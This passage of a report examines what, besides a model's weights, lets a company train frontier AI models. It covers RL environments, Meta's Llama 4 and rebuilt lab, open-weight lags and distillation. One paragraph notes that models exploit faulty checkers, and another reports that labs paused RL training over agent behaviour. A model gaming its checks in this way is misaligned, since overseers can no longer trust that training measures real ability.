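At these prices, 10,000 typical tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. Mechanize, a supplier, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of compute on each task during training, or $24 million for the same set, so the compute wasted on a cheap task that doesn't improve the model can cost more than the task itself. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but nobody has published what the company spent. For comparison, Barber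 and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

A lab with enough money still has to manage the work. Interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but that it was hard to supervise them, check their work and make sure they weren't having a language model do it. One researcher said that many of the imitation websites on sale were too buggy to be useful. A buyer who can't tell good environments from bad ones may not discover the problem until the training run gives poor results.

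OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in August 2026 that they had paused some RL training because of how their agents behaved, which shows that running environments safely is a skill.

### What an outsider can download

The update rules are public, and so is most of the software for the loop. AReaL, verl, slime and prime-rl are open, as are vLLM and SGLang, the serving programs that most of the libraries use. An engineering team could start RL on a frontier model's weights without writing its own system, but it would still have to adapt an existing one to the model. Hugging Face names four libraries that can load mixture-of-experts models but don't assign the experts to separate chips, so the chips exchange every expert at each pass, which cancels the design's main advantage. The team would also have to choose the limit on old attempts and check that its serving and training software gave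 matching results. Researchers have published ways to do both, but the best settings depend on the model and the cluster.

Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that free software hasn't made large runs easy. One founder said that companies trailing the leaders tended to use environments to collect successful attempts, then train on those directly, because large RL systems were hard to build. Someone with a frontier model's weights could do the same with that model's successful attempts. This method needs no update rule or fast exchange of weights, but it mostly teaches another model what the frontier model can already do.

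Tasks and checkers are much less open. Prime Intellect pays people to build public environments, many of them from existing benchmarks and textbooks. Leading companies train mostly on private sets, which they either built in-house, partly to hide their training priorities, or paid to use exclusively. Someone with the weights can use the model to write tasks, judge answers and find which problems are still hard for it. But a model that exploits faulty checkers is a poor judge of whether a new checker is sound, so people would still have to read the model's attempts.

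## How much of the ability lies in experienced teams, and can it be hired?

Meta is a useful test case because in 2024 it had the training code, data and records behind Llama 3 as well as the weights, and it had plenty of money and chips. Goldman (2024) reported in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. Meta was by then training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called bigger than anything he had seen reported elsewhere. But Llama 4 disappointed when it came out in April 2025, and Meta soon began building a new team.

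### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a third called Behemoth, with about 2 trillion weights. Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5 but never released it. In July 2025 Patel and colleagues gave four reasons for the failure.

One was chunked attention. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a passage quadruples the work. Chunked attention cuts the passage into blocks, and a token draws only on earlier tokens in its own block. If a passage of 128,000 tokens has blocks of 8,000, a layer makes about 0.5 billion comparisons instead of 8.2 billion. But the first token in each block can't draw on anything before it. Behemoth also had some layers without blocks. Patel and colleagues think these were not enough for a reasoning model, whose working can run longer than a block. They believe Meta didn't have the long-passage tests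 that would have revealed this.

Another was the way Behemoth assigned tokens to experts. In most mixture-of-experts models each token goes to the *K* experts that suit it best, which can overload some experts and leave others idle. Meta started with the opposite method, called expert choice, in which each expert picks its tokens. With *T* tokens and *E* experts, each expert takes

$$N = \frac{K\,T}{E}$$

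For example, 16 experts sharing 128,000 tokens would take 8,000 each if *K* is 1. This keeps all the chips equally busy, but several experts may pick the same token while no expert picks some others. It also works badly when the model writes text, because the model produces one token at a time, so the experts have almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run. Developers who start with expert choice often do this, but Patel and colleagues say the change left Behemoth clearly worse than a model trained the usual way from the start. They don't say which model they compared it with.

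The third reason was data. Meta had relied on public collections such as Common Crawl but switched during the run to pages from its own crawler. A company's own crawl is generally a better source, but the team had never tested its cleaning and deduplication programs at that scale and struggled with the new pages.

Finally, the team had competing research directions and nobody with the authority to choose between them. Some design choices went into the model without proper ablations, so they remained untested as the team moved up the scaling ladder.

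Patel and colleagues analyze Meta from the outside and present these causes as what they believe. Part of their account has support elsewhere. McKay, in *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta delayed Behemoth because of internal concerns about its performance and direction. According to Fortune (2026), an AI executive who has since left Meta denied in April 2025 that the team had trained on test sets, but that was a different accusation. The evidence for the four specific faults comes from the SemiAnalysis article.

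Behemoth may have been the same run as Meta's 32,000-GPU job, which ran smoothly, because the two have the same number of weights and used roughly the same number of GPUs. If so, Meta was very good at keeping a cluster running and still produced a model it didn't want to release.

### The people who left

McKay reports that only three of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper, from 2023, were still at Meta by the spring of 2025. The other 11 had averaged more than five years at the company. Five went to Mistral, a Paris company founded by two former Meta researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. One each went to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere, Kyutai and Thinking Machines.

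These departures probably hurt Meta, but they don't explain Llama 4's problems well. Mistral's founders left in 2023, and Meta trained its most successful model, Llama 3, after that, with a much larger team than the 14 people on the first Llama paper. The problems that Patel and colleagues describe have more to do with how Meta organised the people it still had.

### Hiring a new team

Zuckerberg led the recruiting. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that he had personally contacted hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

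Patel and colleagues put Meta's typical offer to a researcher at $200 million over four years. That is $50 million a year, about what it would cost to rent the chips for all of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training. Some people at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars. These offers suggest that Meta thought experienced people were scarcer than chips, although it was also paying for speed.

Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, most of them from OpenAI (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, 2026). Later recruits included three more OpenAI researchers and a co-founder of Thinking Machines.

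The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its training software, model design and data selection from the ground up. The new team chose to do this even though Meta had the weights of its earlier models and nearly everything that produced them, more than someone with only the weights would have.

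Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new model scored 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 on its release. Muse Spark did worse on office-style tasks, trailing Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model by a wide margin. Kan and colleagues call Muse Spark arguably a "relative regression", because Llama 3 had led the open-weight models of its time and Muse Spark lagged behind two open-weight Chinese models on most benchmarks.

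Meta then released an update roughly every month from July. Artificial Analysis revises its index, so a score means little without its date. Muse Wonder, for example, had 52 in October and 44 in November, as Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) shows. The table therefore compares each Meta model only with the leader at the time:

| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader | Leader's score |
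|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| October | Muse Wonder | 52 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

The August figures come from OODAloop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, the September ones from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October ones from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. A point may not represent the same difference in each version of the index, so the measured narrowing of the gap is only approximate.

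By this measure Meta went from far behind to fourth place in about nine months, and to second place in about fourteen. That was faster than Kan and colleagues expected. In July, after trying Muse Spark 1.1, they judged it roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models ahead of Muse Spark in April. They didn't expect Meta to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year.

An index score may overstate a model's ability, though. When Muse Wonder came out, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) noted that Meta's claims still had to hold up in independent testing. The frontier also moved again within weeks. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's separate index.

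### Was it the people or the chips?

Meta was adding chips the whole time it was hiring, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Kan and colleagues count five Meta clusters under way, each of at least a gigawatt, and project that Meta will have more AI compute than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Some of that compute will run advertising and recommendations, but SemiAnalysis says most of the new capacity goes to the new lab.

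Llama 4 is the best evidence that chips weren't enough, since Meta had one of the largest clusters in the world and the model was still poor. Muse Spark is further evidence, because Meta says the model matched Llama 4 Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the compute, and a gain like that has to come from better methods. But Meta hasn't shown outsiders the comparison, and Maverick was a weak baseline. Some of the gain was also available to anybody, because other companies had published a year's worth of improvements in the meantime.

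Compute seems to have mattered more in the later models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares scores on the kinds of task the team had targeted in post-training with scores on kinds it hadn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted kinds than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes this to a larger base model, and it trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale site in Ohio. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two models, which may have differed in other ways.

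Meta also used a lot of ordinary skilled labour. In late May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers to write reinforcement learning tasks full-time. That is roughly 1.6 million hours a quarter, compared with the 2.5 million that experts logged on Mercor's platform in the second quarter. Muse Spark improved most between versions 1.1 and 1.3 at carrying out multi-step work, which is what such tasks train. The timing is consistent with the tasks having contributed, although nobody outside Meta knows how many of them were used to train those models.

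The new team probably made the first jump possible, but compute and task-writing probably mattered more for the later gains. A company that hired the same people without Meta's chips would have learned what to build but might not have been able to build it.

Buying a team doesn't always bring its ability, either. Last year Meta paid more than $2.5 billion for Rivos, a chip start-up. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta's existing managers took the engineers for their own projects until little of the original group remained, and Meta cancelled the chip meant to use Rivos's GPU design. Meta later laid off about 30% of the engineers it had gained in the deal. Much of this account comes from former employees, and Ma and colleagues argue for a change of culture, but it describes a plausible way for a company to lose know-how it has just paid for. The Superintelligence Labs recruits, by contrast,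 had their own organisation and Zuckerberg's support.

Experienced researchers also couldn't undo hardware decisions made before they arrived. Ma and colleagues describe a custom AMD chip with half the usual computing silicon. Meta's recommendation teams chose it before the new lab could comment, and the lab's researchers don't want it.

### Starting again elsewhere

Other groups of experienced people have started new companies with less money than Meta, and the results vary a lot.

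Mistral had five of the people who wrote the first Llama paper, and McKay describes its open-weight models as direct competitors to Llama. But when Artificial Analysis reported on Meta's releases in April and September 2026, it compared them with models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several Chinese companies, and not with any from Mistral. This weakly suggests that three years and a strong founding team had not put Mistral at the frontier.

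Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from other leading labs, and it built very large clusters unusually quickly. Its Grok 4.6 tied with the released version of Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026. Yet Kan and colleagues report that the company, now called SpaceXAI, sells Anthropic and Google about $26 billion of GPU capacity a year. It evidently has more chips than it can put to better use itself, so compute is probably not the only thing holding it back.

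Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started in 2025, has had trouble keeping its people. It reportedly rejected a buyout offer from Meta, which later hired a co-founder and at least three others from the founding team. In November 2026 Thinking Machines' open-weight Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, less than two weeks after Meta's cheapest model, Muse Ember, scored 36. Inkling 2 Mini is small by design and does well for the number of weights it uses per token, so its score doesn't show the most the company can do.

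FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts the progress of six new labs with well-known founders, including Thinking Machines and Reflection AI. It puts three on course to reach the frontier only in the mid to late 2030s. This is one forecasting company's opinion, and it assumes that even Google, Meta and xAI can't keep up with the leaders, an assumption that looked less secure after Muse Wonder.

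These companies had people who had already helped to train a leading model, and a holder of stolen weights would not. OpenAI's estimate that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 also assumes people with this experience. Experience seems to let a group build a good model quickly, but no group here has reached the top few places without also having very large amounts of compute.

### What employees may take with them

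California, where many of these companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects specific confidential information, such as code and design documents, but not an engineer's general skill. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Meta can therefore legally bring most of their tacit knowledge, such as a sense of what a healthy training run looks like, but not the old employer's confidential test suites or experiment records.

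In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. The secrets mainly concerned Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as a single supercomputer. Ding had started his own AI company in China while working at Google, so his choice of files is some evidence of what a would-be competitor thinks it needs. But his job was in data-centre software, and he may have taken whatever he could access.

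## Did open-weight releases let others reach the frontier?

Since 2023 several companies have published the weights of strong models, and almost anyone can download them. These releases are the closest thing to an experiment in giving everyone the weights. If having the weights were enough to learn how to build such models, the companies that downloaded them should soon have trained comparable models from scratch, including some that had never trained a large model. Otherwise, most should only have adapted the downloaded models by training them further.

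Open-weight releases are a flawed test of whether having a model's weights lets others reach the frontier. Everyone received the weights at once, so there is no comparison group without them. The weights usually came with a paper, which may have helped recipients more than the weights did. And a company that is happy with a free model has no reason to train its own, so a shortage of new models wouldn't prove that recipients couldn't make them.

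### How far open models trail closed ones

Most discussion of open-weight models is about the delay between the best closed models and the best open ones. Epoch AI computes this delay from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date. To test significance, the analysts repeatedly draw new sets of benchmark results at random from the real ones and recalculate the index. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these trials, they treat it as having caught up.

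By this method, Epoch AI found that the gap averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. The 5% rule favours the open models, and if Epoch AI required them to have the higher score outright, the 2026 figure would be six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer delay. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

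In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar success rate and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also didn't tune the open models for the tasks, so its results may slightly underrate them.

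Other measurements give both larger and smaller gaps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The newest figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score.

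| Who measured | When | What | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in several fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
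| Barry | October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests but only five on AISI's short tasks. Public benchmarks probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers train more aggressively for the public tests. But the post also warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

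A delay in days also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release, and OpenAI had announced GPT-4o exactly 71 days earlier. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a different test, notes that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability. Both findings can hold because the frontier hardly rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

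*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of coding agents, and six months to match GPT-5.2, released soon afterwards. The paper finds that the time has roughly halved with each era. Open models now follow quickly, but they have not reached parity. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had just released Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 arrived three days later. Both score well above Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index.

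### Whose progress the gap measures

These figures all track the companies that publish weights, and they don't directly measure what the people who download them can do. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the gap between open and closed models would fall to zero, but nobody would have learned how to train a model by downloading them. The gap would also grow if companies stopped publishing weights, even if everyone's ability to train models stayed the same.

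Decisions about publishing weights have already changed which companies' models determine the measured lag. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that the open models people discussed used to be almost always Meta's Llamas, but that over the past year they had all come from China. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of that difference exists because the strongest American companies keep their best weights private.

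### What the recipients built

Most developers who downloaded open weights adapted them. Meta gave the first Llama's weights to researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked them within about a week. Five weeks after the release, a group led by Berkeley researchers had built a chatbot, Vicuna, by fine-tuning Llama on conversations people had shared from ChatGPT. Adaptation then became routine, and by April 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models that other developers had derived from its Qwen family. In a typical recent case, the finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's open models for financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

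A much smaller group trained models of its own. The table sets some of them beside recipients who stopped at adaptation:

| Recipient and model | What it received | What it trained itself | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley-led group, Vicuna | Llama's weights and paper | A short fine-tuning stage | 5 weeks |
| Mistral, Mistral 7B | Llama's paper, and people who had built Llama | The whole model | 7 months |
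| 01.AI, Yi-34B | Llama's weights and paper | The whole model | 8 months |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek LLM 67B | Llama's weights and paper | The whole model | 9 months |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V3's weights, paper and some code | The whole model | About 4 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | The same | The whole model | 6.5 months |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | The same | The whole model | 11 months |
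| ByteDance and Tsinghua University, DAPO | DeepSeek-R1's paper, and Qwen2.5's weights | The reinforcement learning stage and its code | 2 months |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5's weights | Further training for programming | 7 weeks |

The times run from the release of the model the recipient drew on. They don't show when work started, and some of these teams were already preparing a model before the release.

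#### From Llama to DeepSeek

Mistral, 01.AI and DeepSeek all stayed close to Llama's design in 2023, but each trained its whole model from random weights. By Epoch AI's figures, the existing weights saved them little computation. 01.AI's Yi-34B took 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, three-quarters of what Meta had used for Llama 2 70B, a model twice the size. Yi scored 117 on the index and Llama 2 scored 113, so 01.AI, a start-up in its first year, had overtaken Meta, but it was still behind GPT-4, which had scored 126 that March.

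DeepSeek is the best case for the view that open weights help others learn to build their own models. Its first large language model, released in November 2023, closely followed Llama's design. In May 2024 it replaced Llama's attention with a compressed form and most of the feed-forward blocks with mixture-of-experts layers, and in December 2024 it scaled that design up to DeepSeek-V3. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5, so DeepSeek had gone from a near-copy of Llama to roughly the level of GPT-4o in 13 months. But it mainly took from Llama a structure that Meta's papers describe, and the rest came from its own experiments. It also had an unusual head start, because the hedge fund that owns it had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before Llama existed.

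Other companies then adopted DeepSeek's design in turn. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has the same number of layers, width and compressed attention as V3, but Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, halved the number of attention heads and used its own optimiser. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, also has a very similar structure to V3, even though Mistral's founders had worked on Llama and the company had been training its own models for more than two years. Experienced teams seem to copy designs as readily as newcomers do.

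Kimi K2 also gives the clearest measure of how much V3's weights helped another developer. Moonshot had those weights and used the same design, yet pre-training K2 still took 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about nine-tenths of the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used for V3. The release presumably saved Moonshot some of the search for a design, but the pre-training figures don't include that work.

#### Reproducing R1

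DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper in January 2025, but not the training data or the reinforcement learning code. Within days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model, which learned to check its own work while solving number puzzles.

Matching DeepSeek's results at a larger scale was harder. The DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reported scoring 47% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after applying reinforcement learning to the same model. With the published update rule, GRPO, the team got 30%. They changed how the rule limits each update, how it weighs long answers and which questions it learns from, and reached 50% about two months after R1 came out. The team complained that the reports on o1 and R1 left out key details. Without that know-how, a strong group with plenty of chips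 started 17 points behind DeepSeek and took a few weeks to close the gap.

Here open weights did help people learn to build. The DAPO team could experiment with post-training without first pre-training a 32-billion-weight model, because Alibaba had already trained one. Groups that could never afford pre-training have also used open models to practise post-training.

#### A product on somebody else's base

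Cursor, which makes a programming editor, released Composer 2 in March 2026. The company didn't confirm that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until users noticed. According to one of its employees, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the final model's total compute. Cursor's own training was substantial, and starting from an existing model was a good commercial decision, but the release doesn't show whether Cursor could have trained a base model as good as Kimi K2.5.

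The record fits the second prediction better. Adaptations far outnumber new models, and the companies that trained whole models already had large clusters and people who knew how to use them. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed Meta got with Llama, Kimi K2's pre-training would cost about $4 million, which many companies could pay. Some of them probably couldn't use the money well, but many others must have had no reason to train a model.

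The followers also caught up with models whose weights they never had. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, although OpenAI had published neither the weights nor the method. Having the weights can't have been necessary to catch up in that case.

### What else could explain the fast followers

#### Published work

Knowing that something is possible helps followers, as it did with the atomic bomb, and public descriptions help further. Epoch AI cites a small group of academics who, with limited public information, nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute.

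The leading labs read papers too, so an idea that DeepSeek publishes is as useful to OpenAI as to Moonshot. A company that learns of a new method on release day still has to train a model with it, which takes perhaps three months. Published work can explain how followers stay close to the leaders, but it gives followers no obvious way to overtake them.

#### Training on rivals' outputs

A developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which is usually called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, which companies use to make smaller versions of their own models, from distillation that breaks the terms of service. The results of distillation depend partly on how many answers the developer can collect and how much compute it has to train on them.

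DeepSeek demonstrated the authorised kind by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on R1's answers. Epoch AI gives the scores:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

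The larger students came close to R1, but none passed it. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to get that close, compared with the trillions used in pre-training.

Some companies certainly train on a rival model's answers without permission. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens that way. How much this helped is uncertain. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason these companies have followed so quickly, because the answers are only one part of a much longer process. Epoch AI guesses that the method lets a follower use several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without closing it. The follower would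 still need its own reinforcement learning, since a model learns much of its reasoning from its own attempts.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has become the main test case. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the model did well on general tests but scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, against 76% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers and that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of those answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Claude Fable.

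The pattern fits, but it is weak evidence. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking tasks, and CAISI cautions that its estimate of the model's hacking ability rests on this one test. Claude Fable 5 could have helped improve only the last stages of K3's training, because Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot had promised K3's weights for the end of July, about seven weeks later.

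Someone with Fable's weights would be better placed than any of these companies, because they would face no filters or account bans and could read the model's full reasoning, which companies usually hide from users. This access would probably let them bring a weaker model close to Fable quickly, but not past it.

#### Compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI regards compute as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and thinks the gap between leaders and followers has stayed steady because the ratio of their compute has stayed steady. On that view, the followers' other advantages let them stay only a few months behind on a fraction of the budget, and more chips would let them narrow the gap.

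Among the recipients of open weights, those that built their own models generally had more compute than those that adapted released ones. DeepSeek and Huawei used thousands of chips each, and Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000. But the companies that could assemble such clusters were also the ones that could attract good researchers.

#### Experienced people

Several of the followers had experience training models before there were any weights to copy. According to CAISI, researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it has released its own models since March 2021, almost two years before the first Llama. Its GLM-5.2 model is therefore poor evidence of what open weights do for a newcomer.

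Toner notes that the secrets of model training can often be stated in a sentence or two, and that researchers frequently carry them from one employer to the next. Epoch AI doubts that this helps the followers much, because people move in both directions and the leaders pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The Chinese companies probably learned more from building one model after another at home than from people returning from American labs.

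Telling these explanations apart would require a company that had the weights, the papers and plenty of chips, but nobody who had trained a large model before. None of the builders in the table clearly fits, because anyone about to spend that much on chips also tries to hire people with that experience.

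## How much of the know-how has been published?

A few developers now publish nearly everything behind their models, including the data, the code and some of their mistakes. A company with plenty of chips but no staff who had trained a large model could therefore read a great deal before training its first.

### What an outsider can read and run

Ai2's Olmo 3 is among the most complete releases. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts Olmo 3's main dataset at about 6 trillion tokens, with a separate collection for post-training. Ai2 says users can trace steps in the model's reasoning back to the training data that produced them.

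Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models along with long technical reports, software and much of the training data. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Huawei and other Chinese companies describe their methods in detail but seldom release the data. Training software is also free, including Narayanan and colleagues' open Megatron-LM and much smaller programs for beginners. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) describes one of these smaller programs, which has seven contributors and comes with a course and a tutorial for training a first model.

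Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index, also scores how open each model is. It gives up to 6 points for the availability of the weights and up to 12 for disclosure of the data and methods, then scales the total to 100. Olmo 3 has 16 of the 18 points, or 89. It loses two only because its data licences require users to credit the source, which hardly matters to someone who wants to learn from the model. But Artificial Analysis awards no points for a record of failed experiments, so a developer can get full marks for its methods without explaining what it tried and dropped.

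### Two detailed records

The training run for Marin's 32-billion-weight model has perhaps the most thorough public record of any run its size. Marin aims to record every step from the raw data to the final model, including failed experiments. Outsiders can download the training code, open the logs and read a phase-by-phase retrospective of the run.

The retrospective includes small decisions that a paper would normally leave out. Marin explains that the team cut its batch from 8,192 passages to 7,680 while using three equal groups of Google's TPU chips, because 8,192 isn't divisible by three. The team went back to 8,192 when it moved to other chips. The retrospective also describes failed attempts to control the loss spikes and a final phase that the team discarded because of poor shuffling. FriendliAI's *Marin 32B Base*, a copy of the model's description, shows that the replacement for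 that phase did far better at coding and mathematics.

Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days one person kept the run moving. But other people had developed the recipe on an 8-billion-weight model, written the software and built the data, and outsiders gave advice throughout.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a model with 3 billion weights, trained on 11 trillion tokens. It gives the architecture, the exact data mixture for each of three stages of pre-training, and the method for teaching the model to reason. In October 2025 Hugging Face added a long guide, *The Smol Training Playbook*. It first discusses whether the reader needs to train a model at all, then covers how to choose a baseline, how much compute ablations take, and how to change a design without taking too many risks at once. It also describes problems the team ran into, such as a subtle bug in tensor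 parallelism.

The guide explains why the team rejected some options. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary, says the team ruled out a mixture-of-experts design because the model had to run on phones and similar devices, which have little memory. The team tested most choices on a model of 1 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens. At the chip speed Meta got with Llama and $2 per chip-hour, each trial would cost a little under $400. The full run took about 730 times as much computation as one trial.

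Hugging Face's staffing is less clear. In kashifr's Hacker News thread on *The Smol Training Playbook*, a reader guessed from the author list that 12 engineers had worked for at least three months, and put the total cost at $3 million to $5 million. The reader also assumed about 400 GPUs for a month, which would cost less than $600,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If these guesses are roughly right, most of the money went to people and experiments.

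### How good the resulting models are

In September 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, which made K2-V2, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion weights. MBZUAI (2026), the university that runs the institute, called it the largest fully open release in history.

The table compares its largest model with others on the same version of the Intelligence Index in mid-November 2026. The open models' scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, and the closed model's from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, six days earlier.

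| Model | What is public | Weights | Weights used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Neither weights nor data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Weights | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Weights | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | Weights, with data and code announced | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
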